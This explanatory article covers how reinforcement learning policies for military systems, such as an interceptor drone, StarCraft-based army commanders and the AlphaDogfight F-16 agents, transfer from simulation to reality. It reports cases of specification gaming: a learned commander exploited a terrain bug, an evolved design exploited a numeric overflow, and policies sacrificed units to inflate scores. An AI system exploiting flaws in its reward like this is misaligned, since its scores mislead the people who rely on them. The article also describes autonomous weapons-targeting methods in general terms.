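# Moving reinforcement learning policies from simulation to real military operations

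## What a simulation-trained policy is and why it can fail outside the simulator

A simulation-trained policy is decision-making software that is trained in a computer simulation and then used in the real world. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that determines what a system does next from what it observes. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward when the result is good, and adjusting it step by step to increase the reward it collects. During training, the simulator supplies the physics, sensors and opponents.

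Military researchers have used this method to train policies that fly fighters and drones, decide when to engage an enemy aircraft, or plan ground battles. Several of the flying policies have controlled real aircraft, but researchers have done hardly any testing outside a simulator of policies that make decisions against an enemy. A policy that does well in training can do much worse in the field, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

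### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes decisions and an environment responds to them, in a repeating loop (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, applied this method to a small military interceptor drone. They trained a neural network to bring the fixed-wing aircraft within three metres of a flying target, which it finds with a single camera in its nose. The intended targets are reconnaissance drones and Shahed-type strike drones, which carry an explosive charge up to 2,000 km.

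The state of the simulated world at any instant includes the true positions, speeds and attitudes of the interceptor and its target. The policy receives an observation instead of the state. In this case the observation consists of 38 numbers, including the estimated direction and distance of the target, the interceptor's own velocity and attitude, and the time since the camera last detected anything. The network takes in three observations at once, spaced half a second apart, so that it has some record of the recent past. From these it computes an action, which consists of four numbers that set the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder. It does this fifty times a second, and its outputs move the control surfaces without going through a conventional autopilot. The simulator then calculates where both aircraft will be at the next decision, and the loop starts again.

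The interceptor also receives a reward at each step. It gains points for closing the distance and for keeping the target near the centre of the picture. It loses points for losing sight of the target, rotating violently, moving its controls jerkily and approaching a stall, when the wing stops producing enough lift. It earns a large bonus for intercepting the target, which shrinks with the time taken. Most of these rewards are examples of reward shaping, the use of intermediate rewards to guide learning when success is rare. An untrained network that moves its controls at random will almost never pass within three metres of another aircraft, so a reward for interception alone would give it almost nothing to learn from. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the interceptor hits or misses, stalls, loses the target for four seconds or comes within ten metres of the ground.

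Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by g^k, where the discount factor g is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with g = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The discount factor can also be read as a chance of 1 − g that everything ends at the next step, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − g) steps ahead. Van Hamersveld and colleagues raised g from the usual 0.99 to 0.999 to encourage longer-term planning. At fifty decisions a second, that extends the horizon from about 2 seconds to about 20.

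The team trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm that shifts the network towards actions that led to better returns and limits how far any one update can move it. The training and the comparison with two classical guidance methods took place in simulation. After training, the team put the network on a real aircraft, and it intercepted manoeuvring fixed-wing targets in flight. The targets were the same hobby-grade model of aircraft as the interceptor, not enemy drones.

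### Why armed forces train in simulation

Cost is the usual reason for training policies in simulation, and DSIAC, an information centre of the US Department of Defense, puts it first. The policies learn by trial and error, which takes a great many trials. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) trained "artificial commanders" at the US Army Research Laboratory in an adapted version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Their policies needed more than 40 million training steps to reach satisfactory results. With 35 processors, the team could run 8 million steps a day, or 12,800 battles, which is more than any army could stage as exercises, and still found that too slow.

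Training in simulation is also safer. A policy early in its training stalls, crashes and collides, and a simulated crash does no damage. An interceptor of the kind described above is also a single-use weapon, so in real training it would be destroyed even when it succeeded. Some of the most important events, such as an incoming missile or the loss of a sensor at a bad moment, happen too rarely in real flying for anyone to learn from them by repetition.

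The last main reason for training in simulation, which is specific to the military, is that there is no enemy to practise against. A simulator can supply one, but DSIAC notes that it is often impossible to model precisely how an adversary acts. The simulated opponent is therefore one of the least trustworthy parts of the simulation.

### The gap and its four sources

Let J stand for the average return of a policy, or for another agreed score such as its win rate. The sim-to-real gap is then

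J_sim(policy) − J_real(policy),

the score of the policy in the simulator minus the score of the same policy in the real system. A policy that wins 90 of 100 simulated engagements and 60 of 100 real ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, use this definition and add the condition that both sides must apply the same measure in the same way. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, take the absolute value of the difference, and they keep it apart from the mismatch between the simulated and the real world as such. The separation is useful. A simulator can be badly wrong about things that never affect the task, and a sturdy policy can lose little even where the simulator is poor.

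The gap is easier to define than to measure. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, describes the gaps as "still mostly notional" despite some early attempts to quantify them. Measuring J_real for an interceptor requires a series of test flights, and no measured value exists for a war plan.

Da and colleagues group the causes of the sim-to-real gap by part of the training loop: observation, action, transition (how one state follows from another) and reward. For military systems, it is convenient to combine action and transition as "dynamics and timing" and to treat opponents as a separate cause.

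Observations differ because real sensors make larger errors than simulated ones, or different kinds of errors. The interceptor's software estimates distance from the width of the box it draws around the target in the image. If the box covers only the fuselage and not the wings, the software overestimates the distance, and a box half the correct width doubles the estimate. Detection also fails often at long range. In the camera model of van Hamersveld and colleagues, the drone detects a target 150 metres away about 40 per cent of the time, and one 300 metres away about 18 per cent of the time. A simulator that reported exact positions would not have exposed the policy to these errors or missed detections.

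A simulator can misrepresent timing and dynamics. Picture processing takes time, and if the interceptor rolls in the meantime, its software combines an old picture with a new attitude and places the target in the wrong direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, describe the same fault on the output side, where a command takes effect slightly later than it did in the simulator. The simulated physics may also be incomplete. Van Hamersveld and colleagues penalised their policy for approaching a stall instead of modelling flight beyond it, so if a real aircraft stalls anyway, its policy has had little training for those conditions.

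A policy trained with the wrong reward learns to achieve the wrong goal. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this the objective gap, meaning that success in the simulator is not success in reality. In the StarCraft scenario, the army team gave 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and deducted 10 for each of their own, so losing one unit to destroy two raises the score by 10. Goecks and colleagues report that their policies sacrifice units when that raises the final score, which a human commander may find unacceptable, and that balancing penalties against other goals is hard.

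Finally, simulated opponents are usually simple. In one version of that scenario, the enemy followed the same script in every battle, and in the other, the game's built-in bot controlled it. A policy can learn to beat a script without learning to fight other opponents. Aljalbout and colleagues warn of the same effect with simulated people in general, who tend to move in fixed patterns that a policy can exploit. A real enemy can also search for a policy's weaknesses, as researchers have trained adversarial policies to do.

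The four sources interact in use. For example, an error in the estimated range leads to a poor turn, which puts the aircraft somewhere it seldom went in training, where its next decision is likely to be worse. Engineers call such a change between training and use a distribution shift. *Physical AI* points out that each cause needs its own remedy, so engineers have to diagnose the problem first. Correcting the simulator's dynamics, for instance, doesn't fix a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour. To test the dynamics, engineers replay one sequence of commands in the simulator and on the hardware and compare the responses. If the responses differ, they can measure the system better, add a learned correction (a residual model) or vary the simulator's parameters during training (domain randomisation).

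### How small errors add up

Suppose that a policy is fixed and the simulator is slightly wrong. A result known as the simulation lemma limits how wrong the policy's score can be. It goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in the following form for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

value error ≤ e_R/(1 − g) + g·e_P/(2(1 − g)²)

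The value of a state is the policy's expected return from that state onwards, and the value error is the difference between its simulated and its real value. The discount factor is g, e_R is the largest error in the expected reward for a single step, and e_P is the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities. The L1 error is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the simulated and the real probability. If a simulator gives a radar a 1 per cent chance of losing its target at the next step and the real chance is 1.5 per cent, the L1 error is 0.005 for "loses" plus 0.005 for "keeps", or 0.01. Half of that, 0.005, is the amount of probability the simulator assigns to the wrong outcome.

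The derivation takes one step of the loop and repeats it. The value of a state equals the reward now plus g times the value of the state that follows. Call the largest value error D. Three things can contribute to it:

- The reward now may be wrong by up to e_R.
- A share e_P/2 of the probability may lead to the wrong next state. The best possible future is worth 1/(1 − g), because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), and the worst is worth 0. The mistake therefore costs at most g·e_P/(2(1 − g)).
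- Even where the next state is right, its own value may be wrong by up to D, which counts g times.

Together these give D ≤ e_R + g·e_P/(2(1 − g)) + g·D. Moving g·D to the left and dividing by 1 − g yields the lemma. The factor 1 − g is squared in the lemma's second term because a wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and the error can recur at every step.

With g = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the rewards are exactly right (e_R = 0) and e_P = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0002 = 4.95, or about 5 points. If e_P = 0.01, the bound is about 50 points, half the highest possible return, even though the simulator misplaces only one part in 200 of the probability at each step. A reward error of the same size, e_R = 0.01, would change the return by at most 1 point. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports that the effect of transition errors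 grows with the square of the horizon and that reward errors are much less severe. This is true only when the reward errors are small. A reward that omits what a commander cares about may be wrong by close to 1, which makes the bound close to 100 points, the full range of possible returns.

These figures are a worst case and not a forecast. Lobel and Parr show that the classic bound is loose even as a worst case, because its proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh share of probability at every step for ever, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They keep track instead of how far the simulated and the real futures still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − e_P/2)^t, and the resulting bound is the tightest possible:

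value error ≤ 1/(1 − g) − (1 − e_R)/(1 − g(1 − e_P/2))

| Discount factor g | Transition error e_P | Highest possible return | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 499.5 | 333.1 |

The last row uses the interceptor's discount factor. When the horizon is ten times longer, an error that could reduce the return by about 5 per cent could reduce it by a third.

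Lobel and Parr use a pair of two-state worlds to prove that their bound is tight. A drone that is either flying or crashed illustrates them. It earns 1 point for every step in the air and nothing after a crash. In the simulator it never crashes, but in reality it has a 1 in 200 chance of crashing at each step. With g = 0.99, its simulated value is 100 and its real value is 66.9. The difference of 33.1 is exactly the loss in the second row. The drone can never fly again after a crash, but most simulator errors are milder because the policy can recover from them. For example, an aircraft that a gust has pushed off course can steer back.

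The lemma has limited practical use. Nobody can check the largest error over every state and action of a real aircraft. The L1 measure is also very strict. If two deterministic simulators place an aircraft one centimetre apart, the measure treats their next states as completely different, so e_P takes its maximum of 2 and the classic bound exceeds the highest possible return. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, often prefer measures that account for the distance between outcomes. Engineers can still use the lemma as a qualitative guide. Small errors matter more over long horizons, and most of all when they recur and the damage is permanent.

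### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

The lemma concerns a policy chosen in advance. Training instead selects a policy by its score in the simulator, so the simulator's errors are more likely to overstate that policy's performance than to understate it.

A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose ten policies would each score 50 in reality, and a simulator scores each of them 10 points too high or 10 points too low on the toss of a coin. The simulator is right on average, but the best simulated score will be 60 in all but one case in 1,024, so the winning policy can be expected to score about 10 points lower in reality. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They use Jensen's inequality to show that the expected maximum of several noisy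 estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values, so the bias never makes the best simulated score too low on average. The bias appears even when the errors in the simulator's parameters average out to zero. Training on more variants of the simulator does not increase the expected bias and may reduce it.

Reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator's errors more than picking from a list can, because the policy can learn to steer towards them. Dann and colleagues note that a simulator may be 99 per cent accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, and a policy can learn to visit that transition repeatedly. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong target, so they propose building simulators through a contest in which one player looks for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, and the other corrects the simulator at that point. In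 experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an early case of such exploitation from 1997, when a researcher named Feldt tried to evolve a mechanism that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. Feldt used evolutionary search, which selects among many varied designs, rather than reinforcement learning, but both methods favor whatever scores well in the simulator. Almost immediately, the search produced brakes that scored as nearly perfect, even for heavy bombers. The designs exploited a flaw in the calculation of the force on the cable. Numbers too large for the computer's memory rolled over to zero, so the program sometimes counted an enormous force as zero and recorded a landing without any stress on the aircraft or pilot.

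Goecks and colleagues found in early experiments that a learned commander was exploiting a simulator error that let armoured units cross impassable terrain. In a scenario built around a dry river valley with few crossing points, such an error can decide the battle. They add that these exploits often go unnoticed during training, because the only visible sign is a good score, and are discovered when someone examines how the trained policy behaves. They also note that reinforcement learning can therefore be used to find faults in simulators.

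A more accurate simulator does not necessarily give a better policy. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) notes that in systems that involve chance, predictive accuracy need not correspond to real performance, and that an imperfect simulator can still yield the best real policy under specific conditions. Without such conditions, the guarantees are weaker. Lobel and Parr show that the simulator's best policy falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the value error. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) reports that transferring the simulator's best policy directly cannot, in general, efficiently get closer to the real optimum than the order of the simulator's error, and that getting closer requires experience from the real system.

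### Control, tactical and planning decisions

How much of this matters depends on what the policy decides. Control decisions are about how to fly, such as how much throttle and rudder to use, and are made many times a second. Tactical decisions are about when to engage, fire or turn away. Planning decisions are about what a whole force should do, such as which units attack and where they cross a river.

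At the control level, physics and timing matter most, and engineers can check both. Van Hamersveld and colleagues made three flights to measure their aircraft's aerodynamics before training the policy, then tested the trained policy in flight. If the real aircraft responds differently from the simulated one, the difference will appear in the recorded data.

Tactical policies usually act through a control system, so its faults affect their performance. *BVR Sim* (2026) measures this effect in a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and missiles. A policy trained only on a simulated F-16 fought 960 duels in each of four other aircraft types. It won 45.5 per cent of them on average when each aircraft had a flight controller tuned to it, but only 13.2 per cent when every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings. On the F-22, its win rate fell from 80.1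 per cent to zero. The tactical policy was the same in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of the controller. All the duels were simulated against a single rule-based opponent, so the results do not show how the policy would perform against a human enemy.

Planning policies depend on the simulator for things that nobody can measure beforehand. When Goecks and colleagues turned StarCraft units into tanks and infantry, they took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the scenario's operations order. They estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, aiming for a contest that would challenge both sides. This is reasonable for training, but it means that battle outcomes depend partly on numbers chosen for balance. The team also trained a commander in OpSim, a military planning simulator, over 212,000 battles in 44 hours. Compared with a commander that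 followed rules written by military experts, it cut its own side's average losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised enemy losses from 5.4 to 8.4. Both results are values of J_sim, so they measure performance only in the simulator. Noorani and colleagues expect trouble especially at the planning level, because simulated scenarios are more predictable than real ones and so invite overconfidence in the plans. No peacetime test can expose errors in a model of how an enemy brigade will react the way a test flight can expose errors in a model of a rudder.

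## The AlphaDogfight Trials: producing a combat policy entirely in simulation

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a contest in which eight teams developed software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in one-on-one dogfights. DARPA held them between November 2019 and August 2020 to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a programme that aimed to move such software from simulation to full-size aircraft. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, developed the winning agent, which then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

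That match also took place in the simulator, so the trials measured J_sim but never J_real. Some of the winning behaviour can be traced to assumptions in the simulator because Lockheed Martin, the runner-up, published its training method in detail, and Heron's staff explained theirs in interviews.

### The contest and its simulator

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. APL built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves through the air, and used a model of the F-16. The simulation ran faster than real time, so an agent could fight many battles in a short time.

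Lockheed's team gives the technical details in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). An agent could set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs to the F-16's flight control system fifty times per simulated second, so it had to learn to fly as well as to fight. Many earlier studies of learned air combat had used cruder physics or let the software choose from a short list of ready-made manoeuvres.

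The information the agents received was much less realistic than the physics. Each agent was given the position, velocity, attitude and remaining health of both aircraft, with no sensor noise, so it never had to search for its opponent and never lost sight of the other aircraft.

Before the first event, APL also gave the teams practice opponents of increasing difficulty that they could train against. The simplest, nicknamed "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. A scripted opponent recognised the state of the fight and chose a prepared response, such as braking sharply so that an enemy closing in from behind would overshoot. The most advanced, AlphaMav0, was a policy that APL trained by reinforcement learning.

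The agents improved quickly. At the first trial, in November 2019, they struggled just to fly the aircraft. By the second, in January 2020, the leading agents were performing something like basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard turns and positions that pilots learn for close combat. The pandemic then delayed the final until August, which gave the teams four more months.

### The simulated gun

The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone extending from its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres). The cone had an aperture of 2 degrees, or 1 degree either side of the nose, which makes it about 35 feet wide at a distance of 1,000 feet. Each aircraft began with a health of 1 and lost health at a rate that depended on the distance d in feet:

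damage per second = (3000 − d)/2500, for d between 500 and 3,000, and 0 otherwise

At a range of 1,000 feet, the damage rate was 2000/2500 = 0.8 per second, enough to destroy an undamaged aircraft in 1.25 seconds. At 2,500 feet, it was 500/2500 = 0.2 per second, so destroying the aircraft took 5 seconds. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, which pilots call the hard deck. If both aircraft survived for 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

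This formula made head-on attacks very rewarding. A US Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone, estimates that two fighters meeting head-on are within gun range of each other for about three seconds. If they close at a steady speed, the damage rate climbs evenly from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet and averages 0.5. An agent that kept its nose on the target throughout could therefore inflict 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units of damage, 50% more than it needed to win, on the first pass and before any turning began.

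### How Lockheed Martin trained its specialists

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN (Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers), used a hierarchical policy, in which an upper-level network, the selector, chose which of three lower-level specialist policies should act. Each specialist could fly a complete fight in a particular style.

The team trained all four networks with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a second network (the critic). The critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, the algorithm corrects the critic by comparing its estimate with the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. It then shifts the actor towards actions with high estimated returns.

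The word "soft" refers to a bonus for variety. Leaving out discounting, the algorithm maximises the expected sum of

reward + α × entropy

where the entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its choices among the possible actions, and α sets how much that spread is worth. The bonus keeps the policy trying different actions where rewards are low and lets it settle on a few where rewards are high. The algorithm adjusts α during training. It can also learn repeatedly from old experience, which Lockheed kept in a store of 5 million steps. At fifty steps a second, that is about 28 hours of simulated flying.

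An untrained agent almost never gets an opponent into a 2-degree cone, so Lockheed relied on reward shaping, and retired fighter pilots helped to design the rewards. There were seven terms:

- a reward for being behind the opponent with the nose pointing at it, and a penalty for the reverse;
- a penalty that grew with the track angle, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the opponent;
- a reward for closing in while pursuing, and a penalty for letting the distance shrink while being pursued;
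- a reward for getting the opponent into a firing position;
- a penalty for being in the opponent's firing position;
- a penalty for flying too low;
- a penalty for coming so close behind the opponent that an overshoot was likely.

The control-zone specialist trained with its own mix of these terms and its own range of starting positions. The two shooters shared their terms and starting positions, and differed only in how the rewards and penalties for firing positions varied with distance.

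| Specialist | What the rewards emphasised | Starting positions in training | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there | Half random, half with one aircraft already in the other's gun range | Pursues from a position that is almost impossible to escape |
| Aggressive shooter | Firing positions, with close ones worth more | All with one aircraft in the other's gun range | Attacks from the front and side, at the risk of a counter-attack |
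| Conservative shooter | Firing positions, worth the same at any distance | All with one aircraft in the other's gun range | Holds a firing position even when it does little damage, and evades at all distances |

The reward shaping also made up for a short planning horizon. With Lockheed's discount factor of 0.99, a specialist's effective horizon was only about 2 seconds, which is less time than it takes to get behind another fighter. A policy with so short a horizon can still learn to do this if every small improvement in position is rewarded immediately.

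DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour the designer never intended, and that they can keep the policy from finding the best solution because the designer has already prescribed part of it. For its own agent, APL preferred curriculum learning, in which training starts with an easy version of the task and moves towards the real one as the agent's win rate improves.

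### The selector

Ten times a second, the selector used the state of the fight to score the three specialists and gave control of the aircraft to the one with the highest score. The team froze the specialists before training the selector, so the selector did not have to adapt to policies that were still changing. Freezing them also let the team replace or reuse a specialist without rebuilding the whole agent.

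The selector's reward resembled the contest's damage formula, with an additional term for the track angle. The selector had the same discount factor as the specialists but made only ten choices a second, so its effective horizon was about 10 seconds, compared with 2 for theirs.

Pope and colleagues found that the selector did at least as well as the best specialist against any single opponent, and much better than any one specialist across several opponents. It used the specialists in different proportions against different opponents, such as a copy of itself and an agent that manoeuvred at random.

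### Opponent pools and self-play

Self-play replaces a fixed opponent with opponents that improve along with the policy. APL's system kept a library of earlier versions of the agent, and the newest version trained by fighting them. It fought those with higher Elo ratings, a measure of relative skill from chess, more often. Once the newest version won often enough, the system added a copy to the library and began training the next. DeMay and colleagues say that the opponents need to be varied and close in skill for the agent to keep improving without specialising too narrowly.

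Lockheed trained its agent through self-play and against a changing pool of thirty opponents, choosing opponents based on how they performed. Heron used a larger league of 102 agents that differed in their rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft.

These pools guard against only one of the four sources of the sim-to-real gap. Every opponent flew the same simulated F-16 with the same perfect information and the same gun, so training against even a varied pool could not discourage tactics that worked only because of those conditions.

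### Training time and hardware

Lockheed's system ran many simulators in parallel, each using a recent version of the policy. The simulators sent their experience to a central store, and a learner used it to update the networks, with priority given to the most informative steps. The networks were shallow but very wide, with a single hidden layer of 12,288 units in each specialist and 7,168 in the selector.

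The control-zone specialist took the longest to train. Successive versions of PHANG-MAN used copies of it that had trained for one, two, three and finally four weeks. A selector needed only days, and the last two versions in Lockheed's evaluation differed only in whether their selector had trained for three days or four. The modular design therefore let the team try a new selector without repeating weeks of flight training.

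Heron trained its final agent for about five weeks on its own servers with commercial Nvidia graphics processors. Its vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the equipment wasn't cheap but the company didn't need to rent computing from a large cloud provider.

### When the seventh digit decides a fight

Lockheed's team found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences, about one part in a million, were enough to change the outcome of fights.

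Such differences arise because computers round numbers. Two processors that add up thousands of products in different orders can get slightly different totals. Normally nobody would notice, but in a dogfight each output affects the next input, fifty times a second. If a discrepancy of one part in a million doubled every second, it would be as large as the quantity itself 20 seconds into a fight that could last 300 seconds.

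PHANG-MAN's design and the contest rules also contained sharp thresholds. If the selector rated two specialists almost equally, a tiny change could switch control from one to the other. Damage started or stopped abruptly as an opponent crossed the edge of the gun's cone.

The team dealt with the problem by truncating the networks' inputs and outputs, cutting off their last digits. If one processor produces 0.4127183 and another 0.4127187, both become 0.4127 when cut to four decimal places, and the two aircraft do the same thing. Truncation makes discrepancies much rarer but can't remove them all, because two nearly equal numbers can still be truncated to different values. Lockheed first truncated the selector's values and, in the next version, the specialists' values too.

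This gap arose between two computers running the same simulation. A real aircraft's sensor errors are far larger than one part in a million, so its fights would never repeat exactly. A single simulated fight between closely matched opponents is weak evidence of which is better, and testers need to retest a policy on the computer that will run it.

### How PHANG-MAN performed

Pope and colleagues tested successive versions of PHANG-MAN against three learned opponents: the first version of the full agent and two of the specialists flying alone. The table gives wins and losses for the first version, which had two specialists, and for the version with the best overall record, which had three.

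| Opponent | First version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| First version of PHANG-MAN | 58–18 | 64–15 |
| Conservative shooter | 49–42 | 62–26 |
| Aggressive shooter | 50–45 | 65–16 |

In the first row, the first version beat a copy of itself 58–18. Two identical agents should come out about even, so the test evidently favoured the side being evaluated. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the scores themselves, and they show a clear improvement, especially against the two shooters.

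The comparison also gives some evidence that reward shaping helped. One selector trained with rewards only for firing positions, without the terms for track angle and altitude. Its wins exceeded its losses by 91 across the three opponents, the smallest margin of any version with three specialists. The best version's margin was 134. The versions also differed in other ways, including training time, so the shaping may not account for the whole difference.

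At the final event, the teams' agents fought APL's scripted and learned opponents on the first day and one another on the second. PHANG-MAN was in second place after both days. On the third day it beat the agent from PhysicsAI, a small company, 13 kills to 2 in 20 fights, then lost the final to Heron 16 to 4.

Most fights in the final ended in the first head-on exchange, often with Heron's aircraft nearly destroyed too. PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more hits, but its hits did less damage because it fired from farther away. Inside about 800 feet it tended to break off and position itself for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. At a steady closing speed, the stretch from 800 to 500 feet makes up only 12 per cent of the distance within gun range but 23 per cent of the damage available, so PHANG-MAN gave up a lot of potential damage by breaking off. When PHANG-MAN survived the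 first exchange, it usually gained the better position.

Lockheed's team suspects that its training set-up caused this. The team had trained PHANG-MAN with aircraft that had ten times their normal health, which created a distribution shift between training and the contest even though both were simulated. A perfect head-on pass does 1.5 units of damage, which is enough to decide a contest fight but only 15 per cent of the training health of 10, so in training it made sense to plan for the next exchange. PHANG-MAN also received no information about the opponent's remaining health and no reward for finishing it off, and the team believes that the policy learned to give away fights it had nearly won.

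### Heron's agent

Heron named its agent Falco. The company began with soft actor-critic, the algorithm Lockheed used, but its agents stopped improving. In February or March 2020 it switched to proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind the interceptor drone described above, and Darcey says the agents then began improving again. The reward was simple and depended mainly on the angle and distance to the target.

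Heron said the training took four billion steps. Some press accounts reported these as billions of dogfights, but Darcey explained that each step lasted about a tenth of a second. At that length, four billion steps equal about 12.7 years of flying, or 1.3 million fights of the full 300 seconds. Darcey gave a figure of 31 years, which would require more steps or longer ones.

Nobody programmed Falco to attack head-on. Darcey thinks the tactic came from the league. As its agents mastered conventional manoeuvring, they could no longer get behind one another, and more of their fights ended in draws. Agents that fired during the first approach won more often, and Heron kept the winners. When an opponent avoided the head-on pass, Falco could still turn with it and get behind it.

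Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that Falco was also accurate because it issued commands only about ten times a second, while most rivals appeared to use the full fifty. With fewer corrections, it had to choose a smooth path that would keep the opponent in the cone for the next few seconds. Bell said that when Falco and Lockheed's aircraft pointed at each other, both did damage, but Falco held its aim while Lockheed's slipped for fractions of a second.

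Darcey offered Janes another explanation, saying that Heron had used reinforcement learning for everything from control to tactics while other contractors had relied on expert systems. That does not fit the runner-up well, since Lockheed also trained both levels of its agent with reinforcement learning, though with more guidance from pilots. The two agents differed in algorithm, rewards, league, control rate and structure, so the final shows that Heron's combination was better in this simulator but not which part was responsible.

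### The match against a human pilot

Falco's human opponent, known only by the call sign "Banger", was a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. The display showed Falco's direction and distance, to give Banger some of the information that the agent received automatically.

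The five fights started from neutral positions at different altitudes. In the first four, Falco won quickly with gun attacks as the aircraft met. Banger lasted longer each time, and in the fifth fight he avoided the early shots by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the attack, then took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was sensible, because Heron's agents had flown below it in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had since trained its agents to avoid this, and Falco won that fight too. By the Navy commander's count, Falco made 15 valid gun attacks over the five fights and Banger made none.

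Banger learned during the match, which Falco could not do, but five fights were too few for that to make a difference. Pope and colleagues report that another agent, PHANG-MAN, also beat a weapons instructor 5–0 and was one of four agents to win such a match. Because several quite different agents all beat a highly trained pilot, some of their advantage probably came from the conditions they shared.

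### Which advantages came from the simulator

The simulation gave Falco perfect information about both aircraft. Justin Mock, a weapons-school graduate who commentated on the final, called Falco's aim "superhuman" but pointed out that no pilot has such knowledge in a real theatre of war (Aviation Today, 2020). The knowledge was especially valuable because the gun's cone was narrow. At 2,000 feet, one degree corresponds to 35 feet, so misjudging the opponent's position sideways by that much would use up the agent's entire margin.

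The head-on attack also depended on how the simulator modeled the gun. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to judge the target's range and direction of movement and aim ahead of it. In the simulator, an agent only had to point its aircraft's nose at the opponent. The Navy commander considers a real forward shot possible but unlikely to hit, since the pilot has about three seconds to track, assess and fire while avoiding a collision. Simulated aircraft lost health only through gunfire or by going below the hard deck, so collisions carried no penalty and flying straight at the enemy risked only return fire.

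In practice fights, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from head-on. The simulator enforced neither rule, and DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, acknowledged that both Falco and Banger routinely broke them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger said that years of following the rules shape how people fly, and that the software exploited this. The 5–0 score is therefore a poor measure of how pilots would do once they had practised against attacks that break the rules. Such attacks aren't unrealistic in themselves, because the rules would not apply in a war, and Banger said that an uncrewed aircraft that took such shots would be welcome in combat.

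Other conditions affected only the human side. Banger did not have to endure the acceleration of a 9 g turn, which would have made a real fight harder for a pilot but not for software. But pilots don't normally train in virtual reality, and a rival team at the Georgia Tech Research Institute suggested that the result might have been different in an environment the pilots were used to (GTRI 2020). The institute's Eric Squires also described the contest as proof that software can learn to exploit an environment, and said that a gap remained between the simulation and live flight.

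The organisers conceded most of this. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the trials' unrealistic features. Darcey agreed with critics that the agent had a great advantage and that the result had been oversold, but said the aim was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek said the software had beaten a pilot "in this limited environment" and described the goal as earning the respect of fighter pilots. In an interview quoted in Trevithick's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020), he responded to the objection that dogfights are out of date by saying that they are probably becoming less likely but serve as a gateway to harder missions.

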